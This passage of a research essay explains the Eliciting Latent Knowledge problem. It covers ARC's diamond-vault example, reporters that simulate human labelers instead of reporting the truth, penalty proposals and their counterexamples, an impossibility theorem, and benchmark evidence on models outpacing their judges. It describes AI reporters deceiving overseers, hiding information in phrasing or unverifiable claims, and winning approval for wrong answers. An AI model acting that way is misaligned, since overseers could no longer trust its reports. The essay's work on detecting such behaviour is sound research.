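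AI assistants might close this gap by teaching people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI to speed up "doing science", their term for all the ways people improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. Proposals such as debate and iterated amplification aim to keep the assistants trustworthy, very roughly by breaking hard tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assume that this works as well as it possibly could.

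Their counterexample is that people may need much more computation than gradient descent does to learn what the predictor knows by steps they understand. Gradient descent found the predictor's net because it makes good forecasts, which doesn't guarantee that people can easily reach the same knowledge. For example, a system that can explain why a protein folds the way it does might take far more computation to train than a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The difference matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that uses only slightly more computation than building the same AI without it. Within that limit, the bad reporter simulates the best-informed people that the available computation can produce, and it misses any attack they would not recognize.

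Imitative generalization, a more speculative proposal, drops the requirement that people make discoveries in their own way. It searches through possible changes to the human net and keeps the change that lets people predict the videos best. A person then uses the improved net to operate the vault and to label scenes. If the search works, people get a model about as good as the predictor's. However, the best model for predicting video may no longer include the concept of a diamond.

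### Ontology mismatch

An ontology, in this literature, is the set of things and categories that a person or a model uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues illustrate a mismatch between ontologies with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's current state and its number of live neighbors determine its next state. In their example, the predictor models the cells, but the people who live in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid. From these counts they have worked out that there are various kinds of objects. One kind, which they call D and players of the game call a glider, has a size of 5 and moves diagonally. People can predict where a D will be four steps from now without knowing that it consists of cells.

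To say whether there is a D at some location, the translator has to know exactly which pattern of cells people call a D and look for that pattern in the predictor's state. The simulator needs only the counts and people's rules about how the objects behave. If these people learned the rules for cells through imitative generalization, they would make excellent predictions but might not know how to answer questions about Ds.

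People might be able to work out how the parts of a predictive model correspond to everyday objects. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to aliens giving humanity the code that simulates our universe, along with enough computing power to run it. Discovering those rules could have taken tens of thousands of years, but once people had the code, they might match its parts to familiar objects within a few years. A method that works in the worst case, though, would have to explain how people would recognize the right correspondence for *any* model they might receive. This is the original problem again, in which a person has a net that predicts very well and wants to know where the diamond is.

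Christiano and colleagues don't expect a mismatch as severe as an AI discovering a deeply different physics, though they find the case useful to imagine. An AI might also forecast social trends from principles that never mention individual people. Their main worry is messy computations that have no short explanation, and they note that researchers can recognize some of the structures inside a large language model but not many others. They also allow that such models may mostly use human concepts. This matters because if the predictor has a variable that means "diamond", translating is little more than looking it up.

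In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK. A strategy would probably have to "open up the black box" and let the loss depend on the model's structure as well as its answers.

### Penalizing the simulator

A penalty added to the loss settles a tie. If both reporters match every label, training favors the one with the smaller penalty.

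An obvious approach is to penalize complexity. The simulator has to contain the labeler's whole model of the world, including how its concepts relate, while the translator needs only definitions that link those concepts to the predictor's variables. For a small predictor, the translator is probably simpler. But the translator grows with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the labeler (and may be smaller if the predictor already contains a model of people). In the Game of Life, the simulator's rule that a D moves diagonally would hardly be longer if a D had five million cells instead of five, but the translator would have to store the pattern cell by cell. With large enough patterns, the simulator is simpler and the penalty selects it.

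Penalizing computation time looks more promising. To answer a question, the simulator has to run inference in the labeler's net, whereas the translator may be able to look up something the predictor has already worked out. If the predictor has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on a large share of them, the lookup is slow too. Still, the translator can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done, and this advantage might grow with the predictor. Whether it is enough depends on the training scenes. If a simulator can label them with little computation, the penalty has little effect on it. Harder scenes help only if the translator labels them correctly, and neither reporter can handle an encrypted message, for instance. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that carefully chosen scenes would make the translator consistently faster, which left them more hopeful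 than the earlier counterexamples had.

A related idea is to penalize a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long afterwards. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator also needs the predictor's later computation of the rip, because what the labeler believes depends on it. The penalty therefore counts all the computation behind the variables that the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation.

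The counterexample reverses the order of events. A thief first tampers with the camera so skillfully that nobody will ever notice, and will go in only if the theft can stay hidden. At that point the predictor may already have established that the labeler will see nothing wrong, while the diamond's fate is still undecided. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it finds that either the diamond is safe or the labeler will think it is. Here it stops early and answers that the diamond is safe.

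A penalty can also depend on how a reporter's answers compare across scenes. Two scenes might have nearly the same actions and video, except that the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that scene, a person comparing the two may suspect that it reports only what people would notice. To avoid detection, a bad reporter would need to give consistent answers across an enormous number of possible comparisons, and perhaps answering honestly is the way to do that with the least computation.

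Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is always so. They argue that consistency checks can't establish the truth on their own, because more than one account of the world can be consistent, and people choose between such accounts partly by preferring simple ones. If a consistent false account exists, the effort of finding it probably depends on the complexity of the human model, not the size of the predictor. For a large enough predictor, finding the false account would then take less effort than translation. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check may well give the translator a large advantage.

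These counterexamples rely heavily on the assumption that translation can become arbitrarily demanding while simulating a person remains about as demanding as before. The rules of the game between builder and breaker allow this assumption, but it is much less secure as a forecast about real systems. Christiano and colleagues thought that several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure that this version contained a fundamental difficulty rather than a series of technical ones.

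### Reporters that use the predictor's state as a random seed

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center asked outsiders for better proposals. It received 197 and gave out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*.

Some proposals start from two scenes with identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a hacked camera hides a theft. The simulator gives the same answers about both scenes, while the translator gives different ones, so it seems reasonable to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

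A reporter can earn that reward without reporting what the predictor knows. It runs inference in the labeler's net, which gives a probability for each way the world might be. Then it picks one of those possible worlds to describe, using the predictor's state as a random seed (a number from which a program generates random-looking choices). With the small net above, it would report a theft in roughly one of every 1,900 scenes with a perfect video, and those scenes would be no more likely than the others to contain an actual theft. On matters the labeler can't judge at all, such as what happens out of the camera's view, its answers would vary widely. They would depend on the predictor's state, as the reward requires, but would be useless to the vault's owner. Where simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, this reporter also takes less.

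A better version of the proposal requires the answers to be useful to another AI, such as one that has to guess the predictor's activations from them. Arbitrary choices no longer help the reporter much, but it could still meet the requirement by encoding information in the phrasing of its answers. If developers restrict the phrasing, it could encode the information in claims that nobody can check, such as claims about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this, and awarded prizes to proposals that only this kind of code could defeat.

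Other entrants proposed training a sequence of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. For a very simple predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, and each later reporter should then need only a small change. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because this takes only small updates. The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of making predictions, such as a Game of Life model that had reasoned about cells and begins to reason about gliders too. Translating the new reasoning requires a whole new part of the reporter, and a simulator of the labeler may be simpler to add. The reporter would then be honest about only some of what the predictor knows.

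### The impossibility theorem

A counterexample shows that one strategy fails, but a cleverer strategy might still work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves a more general result, that a large class of training strategies can't guarantee an honest agent.

This training setup can be drawn as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with two additional kinds of node. A decision node stands for an agent's choice, and the arrows into it show what the agent can observe. A utility node gives the score. Developers can base the score only on variables they observe, so no arrow runs directly from a hidden variable to the utility node. For example, an AI might be trained to judge whether a piece of code is correct. An engineer labels snippets without making any mistakes, but the developers also want answers about code with flaws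 too subtle for the engineer to find.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is the actual value of the variable in question, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman gives an honest answer that isn't truthful. If an agent is capable enough and observes enough to determine the answer, its honest answer is also the truthful one, so developers who reward true answers also reward honest ones. This works only if developers can tell which answers are true.

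Economists can get honest forecasts from people by paying them under rules that make reporting their real beliefs the most profitable choice. But the payment depends on the true outcome, which the developers here may never learn, and the reporter has to stay honest after training, when it no longer receives rewards.

One of the theorems covers an evaluator (whoever or whatever grades the answers) that makes mistakes in training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, then every "robustly capable" agent simulates the evaluator. The 10 mislabeled scenes are an example. The theorem applies to every such agent because a robustly capable agent, by definition, gets the best possible score, and a translator that disagrees with 10 labels does not. Real training stops short of the best possible score, so the theorem is less decisive in practice.

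The impossibility theorem itself grants the developers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training. In plain words, it assumes the following:

- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and every question clearly refers to one of them. There is no ontology mismatch.
- In training, an answer scores 1 if it matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 if it doesn't.
- The evaluator's best guess is always right in the training situations and wrong in at least one other situation.
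- The training is indifferent between agents that answer optimally in the training situations. For all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, the training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are optimal for both goals. An agent that matches the evaluator in every situation, in training and outside it, gets a perfect training score, so a training procedure that is indifferent between agents with equal scores may produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the wrong answer, even though its own model of the world contains the right one. The example of 1,000 correct labels and 50 undetectable thefts has the same structure.

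As this sketch suggests, the theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. If developers can't tell which of two agents they will get, and one of them is dishonest, they can't be certain of getting the honest one. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and it would hold even if 99 training runs out of 100 produced honest agents. It shows that the problem can arise under simpler conditions than those in ARC's counterexamples, which involve enormous predictors and alien concepts. Even an AI that shares every one of its developers' concepts could turn out to be a simulator if it is selected only for matching the labels.

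The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior. The theorem is narrower, because it applies only to indifferent strategies, and a strategy that depends only on behavior can still fail to be indifferent because of gradient descent's inductive biases. If gradient descent happened to favor translators, training would produce honest reporters, but developers who didn't know about the bias couldn't be sure the reporters were honest. If somebody established the bias, the training would no longer count as indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

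Methods that use a model's internals can escape in a similar way, because they can treat two reporters differently even when their answers are identical. ARC's penalties do this. So would feedback from interpretability tools, which try to work out what a network is computing by examining its activations and weights. Friedl and colleagues suggest experiments with such feedback, but their theorem gives no reason to expect success, and most of ARC's counterexamples to penalties are aimed at methods of this kind. Friedl and colleagues also leave ontology mismatch to later work, noting that it is unclear what an honest answer would be when the question concerns something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

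### What ARC has done since

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon moved on from most of the strategies in its 2021 report. Late in 2022, its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described a new approach based on how a forecast comes about. Normally the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If the same forecast arises in some other way in a new scene, the owner has reason to be suspicious even if nobody can say what happened. This seems to require less than a full translation of the predictor's variables. In a post from the same period, ARC tried the idea on a very simple case, identifying gliders in the Game of Life by searching for the "reason" behind correlations in a model's output.

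To do this for a real network, researchers need a precise notion of what explains its behavior, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has increasingly worked on developing one. In 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in the ELK report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) lists even the detection of unusual mechanisms as an optional part of its plan, and treats how often a model will cause a catastrophe as a quantity to estimate. ARC has also helped launch a public contest for better ways to estimate the behavior of simple networks with random weights. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its new executive director plans to spend six months on techniques for finding mechanistic explanations of what networks do, and on using those explanations to detect and correct misalignment.

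## Where do the two kinds of imitation differ?

A language model that says a broken mirror brings bad luck and a reporter that says a stolen diamond is still on its pedestal have both learned to predict people's answers. But many of the people who wrote about mirrors knew the superstition was false, while nobody watching the vault's video could have known about the theft. Methods that make a model more truthful often shift it toward the people who were right, which isn't possible when everyone was wrong.

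### Many writers, one labeling process

Pretraining text comes from a huge number of people, and much of it shows what kind of person wrote it, through its vocabulary, its subject or the facts the writer takes for granted. This is why the mixture formula sums over types of writer, with weights that depend on the context. Labels, by contrast, usually come from one process, in which developers hire some people, give them all the same instructions and video, and keep their answers. Unless the developers also give the reporter the identity of the labeler behind each answer, it can't tell the labelers apart and can only learn to predict the process as a whole.

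The loss rewards simulating the labeler. Christiano and colleagues concede that the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since the labels came from a person drawing conclusions from a video. They also quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, who expected trouble with sufficiently powerful systems because the best possible predictor of which button a person presses has to model that person.

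Human feedback can reduce imitative falsehoods, because a rater who reads that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck knows the claim is false and marks it down. In ELK, the same sort of feedback teaches the reporter to imitate the labeler. So even if ratings make an assistant more truthful about superstitions, that is little evidence that they will make a reporter honest about thefts the raters can't see.

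### The text so far, or the camera

A language model bases its answer on the text in front of it, including every hint about who might be writing. A human simulator bases its answer on what the labeler saw. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a formula for an idealized labeler:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here *q* is the question, ω (omega) is what the person observed, *s* is a complete history of the world, and O(s) is what a person would observe in that history. The labeler infers a probability for each history from the observations, and the function "Answer" turns those probabilities into words. If the question is whether there is a cat in the room, the function might return "there was until recently, but it probably left just now." The answer can be subtle, but for a given labeler it depends only on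 the question and the observations.

Rewording the question changes *q* but not the probabilities. A prompt can change the simulator's answer by changing what the labeler has supposedly observed. For instance, if the owner adds that an engineer has found a replay device in the camera, the simulator will answer that the diamond may be gone, as anyone would. But then the owner has supplied the fact the reporter was supposed to reveal. With a language model, by contrast, adding a page of a physics textbook to the prompt can raise the probability of the right answer even if the page doesn't contain that answer.

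Christiano and colleagues tried to exploit how little of the predictor's state the simulator uses. The simulator would work with any predictor that stores the video and the actions in the same way. A direct translator relies on what each of the predictor's other variables stands for, so it would produce gibberish if somebody rearranged them. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter according to how many different predictors it works with.

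A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by including a description of the predictor it will be paired with. It then simulates the labeler when paired with that predictor and answers nonsense when paired with any other. The description adds little complexity to the reporter when the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of physics might be if it tracks a vast number of atoms that all obey a few laws. Christiano and colleagues still thought the penalty was promising when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which seemed typical to them.

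### Somebody has to have known

Suppose writers of type *k* answer a question correctly with probability rₖ, and a prompt or some fine-tuning changes the weights wₖ on the types. The probability of a right answer is then the sum of wₖ × rₖ, which cannot exceed the largest rₖ. For the mirror question, the largest rₖ is close to 1 because some writers nearly always debunk the superstition, so moving the weight onto them solves the problem. Joshi and colleagues used this explanation for why fine-tuning on some true answers improved a model's answers in categories it had not trained on. If no type of writer gives the right answer more than 1% of the time, no prompt that only reweights the writers can do better than 1%. Greedy decoding also fails if most writers give the same wrong answer.

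Picking the most suspicious labeler would not improve accuracy on pairs of scenes with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one scene and secretly stolen in the other. A trusting labeler says the diamond is on the pedestal in both scenes and misses the theft, while a very suspicious one says it is gone in both and is wrong about the safe diamond. Any other rule that gives one answer per video, including a vote among labelers, also gets one scene in each pair right and scores 50%.

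The labeler in the earlier example put the chance of a theft at 1 in 1,900 after seeing a perfect video. Someone who believes that half of all successful thieves fake the feed would put it at 2.6%, but would give the same estimate for every perfect video, whether or not there had been a theft.

A thief knows about the theft, so staged thefts can provide good labels for any trick a person can devise. The worst case requires a trick that no person understands, or one that leaves no trace in anything people can observe.

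The knowledge gap is everything a model knows that its labelers don't. The observation gap is the part of the knowledge gap that no labeler could learn from the available evidence. If replayed camera footage has a faint flicker that only camera technicians would notice, an ordinary labeler's ignorance of the replay belongs only to the knowledge gap, and the developers can hire a technician to spot it. If the replay is perfect, the labeler's ignorance also belongs to the observation gap, because even a technician couldn't detect the replay.

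### More labels

Developers who worry about bad labels might ask several people to judge each scene. Suppose each labeler slips up on 10% of scenes, independently of the others, and presses the wrong button. There are 10,000 training scenes, and in 200 of them a replayed feed makes every labeler believe that a stolen diamond is safe. (A slip on one of these 200 produces the right label by accident.) The developers train on the majority's answer, and on average the labels contain these errors:

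| Labelers per scene | Wrong labels, 9,800 ordinary scenes | Wrong labels, 200 replayed scenes | Share of errors due to the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 180 | 16% |
| 3 | 274 | 194 | 41% |
| 9 | 9 | 200 | 96% |
| 21 | 0 | 200 | 100% |

Voting removes almost all the slips but not the blind spot. Errors on replayed scenes rise a little, because voting also removes slips that happened to give the right answer.

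This does not steer training away from the simulator. Suppose the direct translator is right about every scene and the loss counts disagreements with the labels. With one labeler per scene, the translator disagrees with 1,160 labels. The simulator disagrees with 1,000, because it can't predict the labelers' 980 slips on ordinary scenes or their 20 on replayed ones. With 21 labelers, the translator disagrees with 200 labels and the simulator with essentially none. The simulator's lead grows from 160 to 200, and the noise no longer partly obscures it.

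In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran a small experiment of this kind at OpenAI. They took the activations of a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family on a set of science questions and trained simple classifiers on them to judge answers. The supervisor classifier was given only some of the numbers in the activations. The student classifier was trained on the supervisor's labels and given all of the numbers, so it could reproduce every one of the supervisor's mistakes. The student ended up hardly more accurate than its supervisor.

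Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisor's error rate. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that saw 300 of the numbers. The student became about as accurate as the original labels, because it averaged away the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

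To address labelers' blind spots, Christiano and colleagues recommend labels from people who might make different mistakes, along with a small amount of extremely careful data. Suppose camera technicians would recognize 150 of the 200 replays. The other eight members of a nine-person panel would outvote a single technician, so the developers have to know to trust technicians on this question and give their answers more weight. This is the same kind of selection that works on writers, and it still leaves the 50 replays that the technicians also miss.

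### When to trust the one that disagrees

If enough writers knew the answer, developers can easily correct a model that imitates writers by giving it a more informative context, fine-tuning it on checked facts, or, when the majority is right, lowering the temperature. More of the same answers won't correct a reporter that simulates the labeler, so developers need another source of information. They might add a sensor that shows what the camera missed, or use a penalty that depends on how the reporter computes its answers.

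Christiano and colleagues also say that if they were handed a powerful AI with unrealistically little time to prepare, they would train many reporters, with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if *any* of them reported tampering. They argue that when reporters agree on the training scenes but disagree on a new one, the reassuring answer most likely comes from a reporter that does something like simulating people. An alarming answer that no person would have given is therefore worth heeding, even if only one reporter in twenty gives it.

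This rule needs at least one reporter that isn't a simulator, and hiring more labelers doesn't produce one. Christiano and colleagues point out that the argument for the rule also fails if training rewards any reporter for being alarming or for differing from the others, because the developers would then have trained the lone dissenter to dissent.

### Misconceptions that nearly everyone shares

The two kinds of imitation look more alike when very few writers were right. In the earlier example, 30% of writers knew the answer, and a page that favored them ten to one raised their weight to 81%. If only one writer in a thousand knows the answer, the same page raises their weight to only about 1%. To reach 50%, the context would have to favor them by about a thousand to one.

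Imagine a model whose training text stops in 1980. Almost every doctor in that text blames stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but researchers later showed that a bacterium causes most of them. Suppose the model has learned from thousands of case histories that patients who took antibiotics for other illnesses often recovered from their ulcers too. Like the labelers who can't see the theft, almost all of the writers would lack relevant information that the model has, so asking the model to answer like a good doctor would produce the wrong answer.

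The ulcer example differs from the theft example because people could look for the bacterium, and eventually did. The model's advantage was part of the knowledge gap but not the observation gap. Pretraining can therefore produce a case where there are almost no writers who know the answer to select. The important difference is whether people could find out the answer, and the stage of training is only a rough guide to that.

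### A writer who knows more than any human

Collin Burns, first author of the papers on discovering latent knowledge and on weak supervisors, has argued that a strong predictor might not need anyone in its training text to have known the answer. He imagines that somebody has the true answers to a set of very hard questions that the model can answer but no human can. If a prompt lists several of these questions with their answers, followed by a new question of the same sort, a good enough predictor should continue with another right answer, because text that has been right ten times in a row will probably be right the next time. Burns thinks this is quite likely, either by default or with slight changes to how developers train such models.

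In the mixture formula, the prompt moves weight onto a writer who knows more than any human. No such writer produced any of the training text, but a model that can combine skill and accuracy in new ways may still assign this writer a small probability.

A small probability might be enough. Suppose the model starts by putting the odds of a superhuman writer at one in a million, the questions have yes/no answers, and human writers are right about them half the time. Each correct answer in the prompt doubles the odds. After 20 they are roughly even, and after 30 they are more than a thousand to one in favor of the superhuman writer. (This treats the model as an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which real ones only approximate.)

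The argument assumes that someone can supply the answers. Sometimes this is realistic. We will know the result of next year's election next year, and the factors of a very large number are hard to find but easy to check. However, nobody can write a correct example about a theft that leaves no trace.

It also assumes that the model connects what it knows to language. Burns himself raises this worry, citing MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program whose superhuman knowledge of Go has no connection to words. A vault's predictor trained on video might also lack that connection.

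The most important assumption for ELK is that the examples pick out the right writer. One writer might be right about everything, while another is right wherever the answer eventually becomes known and otherwise says what well-informed people believe. The prompt contains only questions whose answers became known, so both writers would have answered all of them correctly. The examples therefore don't change the relative odds of the two writers. If the model initially assigned the second writer ten times the probability of the first, that ratio would be the same after 30 examples or 30,000.

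The direct translator and the human simulator fit the training set equally well, and the same problem arises here with the prompt. A model might favor "right about everything" because it is the simpler description, but that depends on how the model represents truth and opinion, on which Burns and Christiano have disagreed in degree. Burns's argument is considerably stronger for questions that people can settle later, which include many that matter in practice.

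### Why pretraining makes the labeler easier to simulate

ARC hoped that a complexity penalty would rule out the simulator, at least for small predictors, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of the labeler. But a predictor trained on human text already has a model of how people think.

Suppose a complete description of the direct translator takes 50 units of length, and a description of the labeler's view of the world takes 200. A complexity penalty then favors the translator. But if the predictor already contains a good model of what people would say, and the reporter needs only 5 units to locate it and apply it to the video, the penalty favors the simulator.

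In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues write that if the predictor and the reporter train together, it "seems almost inevitable" that the reporter will reuse some of the predictor's model of people, but they left this out of their main argument. Techniques that prevent such reuse don't stop the reporter from building its own model of people, which can still be simpler than translating. Their counterexample also covers predictors in any domain, including those that process no text, which is a good reason to choose it as the worst case. In a language model, though, the predictor and the reporter would ordinarily share a model of people.

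Researchers are already using these models of people. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) evaluates a method in which a base model receives a conversation as plain text, followed by a speaker's name, and writes what that person says next. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) comes closer to simulating a labeler, because its models also predict how the user would rate the assistant.

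In that second study, a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters predicted ratings about as accurately as Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model given only a prompt. Accuracy improved steadily from the smallest version, with 4 billion parameters, to the largest. The simulators predicted feedback best when they represented only the rating, and wrote more realistic messages when they also represented the user's thoughts. A reporter that simulates its labeler needs to predict only the judgment, which may be easier than learning to imitate the person convincingly. The simulators were trained on data about users, so the results show that models can learn to predict a person's ratings, but not whether a reporter would learn this without being trained to.

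Burns and colleagues consider differences in "imitation saliency", or how easily a model's internal features let it imitate its supervisor, a major reason their results may be too optimistic. In their experiments, small language models supervised larger ones. Pretraining teaches a large model a great deal about what people think and say, but it doesn't specifically teach it what a small language model would get wrong. A large model may therefore avoid copying a small model's errors partly because they are much harder for it to predict than a human labeler's errors would be.

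To test how much this could matter, the researchers made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's own opinion. They measured the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct labels. On the original tasks, ordinary training on the supervisor's labels had recovered about 0.2 of the gap. With the verdict in the question, it recovered 0.002, with a margin of error of 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero.

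This case is extreme because the labeler's opinion isn't normally printed next to the question. Copying the opinion will be harder when the model has to infer it, though perhaps not much harder if the model was trained on enough text by people like the labeler.

Pretraining on human text also makes honest answers easier. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about diamonds, thefts and cameras, so its own variables may correspond closely to the labeler's, and the translator's 50 units might shrink to 5 as well. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone which of the two functions would then need fewer units. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues suggested that large language models might become harder to understand as they reached and passed human abilities. If so, they wrote, it would be increasingly unclear whether a model was using words to explain its own beliefs or to predict what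 a human would say.

### Three questions to ask of an experiment

A finding about current models transfers if it also holds in the ELK worst case. A success is weaker evidence of transfer if the truth was in the model's training text, if the labelers could have checked it, or if it was easy to read off. Even if none of these conditions holds, the success may not transfer. Failures carry over more easily. If a model copies its labelers' mistakes even when all three conditions hold, there is little reason to expect the same method to do better when none do.

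As far as anyone knows, the finding from fine-tuning on TruthfulQA depends on someone having already written down the truth, because the questions are about matters that well-informed writers have settled. Burns and colleagues call the corresponding problem in their work "pretraining leakage". Simple science questions like the ones they used very probably appear in some form in the pretraining text, so their strong models had most likely been trained on correct human answers to them.

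Burns and colleagues also ran an experiment designed to avoid this. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6% accuracy, labeled 40,000 pictures. They used those labels to train a simple classifier on the activations of one of the strong students, a model from the DINO family. The classifier reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when it was trained on correct labels. The DINO models had learned from images without any labels, so this result is better evidence on the question than most.

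The two kinds of imitation differ in whether labelers can check the answer. Ratings improve answers about mirrors because raters can look up the superstition. The image experiment worked with a poor labeler, AlexNet, but AlexNet was right more often than not on the same kind of pictures that the researchers later used for the test. Taken together, its labels pointed toward the right categories. In the observation gap, the labels are wrong in the cases that matter, or those cases never appear in training.

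The image experiment probably depends on the truth being simpler to read out than the labeler's opinion, because its classifier could use only a weighted sum of the activations. DINO models learn features that separate one kind of object from another, but their training doesn't particularly encourage features that predict when AlexNet will confuse two breeds of dog. A language model's training, however, strongly encourages it to learn what people believe.

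Christiano and colleagues note that even in the easy case, where a single unit of the network tracks whether there is a diamond in the room, researchers might instead find a unit that tracks whether a human *thinks* there is one. They suggest telling the two apart by how each relates to other units. In the hard cases, the truth is a very complicated function of the network's activations, possibly more complicated than the predictor itself. A reporter could then fabricate whatever structure the researchers hope to find.

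## How far do today's models know more than the people who judge their answers?

In 2022, Collin Burns considered GPT-3 at most human-level, so human feedback was more or less enough to align it. He expected the hard problem to come with a later model whose claims people couldn't assess, and he thought it unclear how experiments on 2022 models could help solve it. Four years later, the people who judge answers no longer know more than the models in several fields. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, correctly answers nearly all of a set of graduate-level science questions that skilled people outside the field mostly get wrong, even with half an hour and web access. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model, and mathematicians could not quickly tell how many were correct.

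Whether any of this resembles the stolen diamond depends on why the judges can't keep up.

### Time, expertise, observations, concepts

A guard who has three minutes to review ten hours of footage lacks time, and would see the thief if given the whole night. A guard who misses a faint flicker that a camera technician would spot lacks expertise, and anyone who watches a perfect replay lacks observations. If the vault also logs the voltage on every transistor, and the thief gets in by an effect that no physicist has described, the log contains the evidence but nobody has the concepts to interpret it.

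Developers can close gaps in time and expertise by spending money, and the ELK argument allows them to spend freely. Worst-case ELK is therefore about thefts that leave no trace people can observe, or that leave traces no person has the concepts to interpret. Missing concepts are easier to remedy than missing observations, since people do invent new concepts, though ARC doubted that they could always do so cheaply enough.

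Real developers have budgets and deadlines, so their labelers often lack time and expertise as well. Most of the evidence about current models concerns those two limits.

### Graduate-level science

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Experts in those fields wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't settle them. Researchers often use only GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The human and GPT-4 scores below come from *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), and the Astra score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

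| Who answered | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts, over 30 minutes each on average, with web access | All 448 | 34% |
| Experts with a PhD in the field or working toward one | All 448 | 65% |
| GPT-4, when GPQA came out | Diamond | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Diamond | 96.0% |

Guessing scores 25%. The experts' score rises to 74% after leaving out questions where they later recognized that they had made clear mistakes. *Sanity Checks* instead describes the omitted questions as ones the experts identified as flawed in retrospect.

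Astra's 96% and the experts' 65% in the table aren't directly comparable, because they answered different questions. Diamond keeps a question only if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not, so those experts would score 100% on it by construction. Astra's result means that it nearly always agrees with experts where experts agree with one another. If it knew better than the experts on some question, the answer key would count its answer as wrong, so GPQA can't measure knowledge beyond the experts' own. It also can't separate today's models well, since the five other models in OpenAI's comparison, including Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash, score between 92.6% and 95.3%.

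The gap to non-experts is large, though, and it matters for training. Suppose a non-expert who is right 34% of the time grades a model by comparing its answers with her own. If the model is right 96% of the time, and its errors are independent of hers, she marks a right answer wrong in about 63% of cases. If half of all non-experts like her choose the same wrong option on some question, a model that gives that option wins approval half the time, while a model that gives the right answer wins it at most half the time and probably less. Training on her grades would teach the model her mistakes. Real raters can change their minds after reading the model's explanation. That helps when the explanation is sound, but it also means a model can win approval for a wrong answer by arguing for it.

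### When the experts' answers are wrong

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee correct labels. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI, consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical one takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. On June 12, 2026, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

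An error in a problem doesn't necessarily make its official answer wrong. But *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that scores rose for all models on the corrected set while the rankings stayed much the same. We would expect this if some correct answers had been marked wrong under the old answer key.

The errors in FrontierMath are worrying for ELK because they survived vetting by specialists, and their rate was far above what Christiano and colleagues thought a reporter's training could tolerate. The comparison is unfair in one way, since ELK's training scenes are supposed to be easy. But FrontierMath was a small dataset that experts had prepared with unusual care, and ARC recommended using such data as one remedy for labelers' blind spots.

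Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to a subset of it, a conflict of interest that Epoch discloses. Still, a mathematician who disagrees with the model on one of these problems can no longer assume that the model is wrong.

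### 722 manuscripts

Unlike benchmarks, which have answer keys that may be faulty, open research problems have no key, so somebody has to read the proof.

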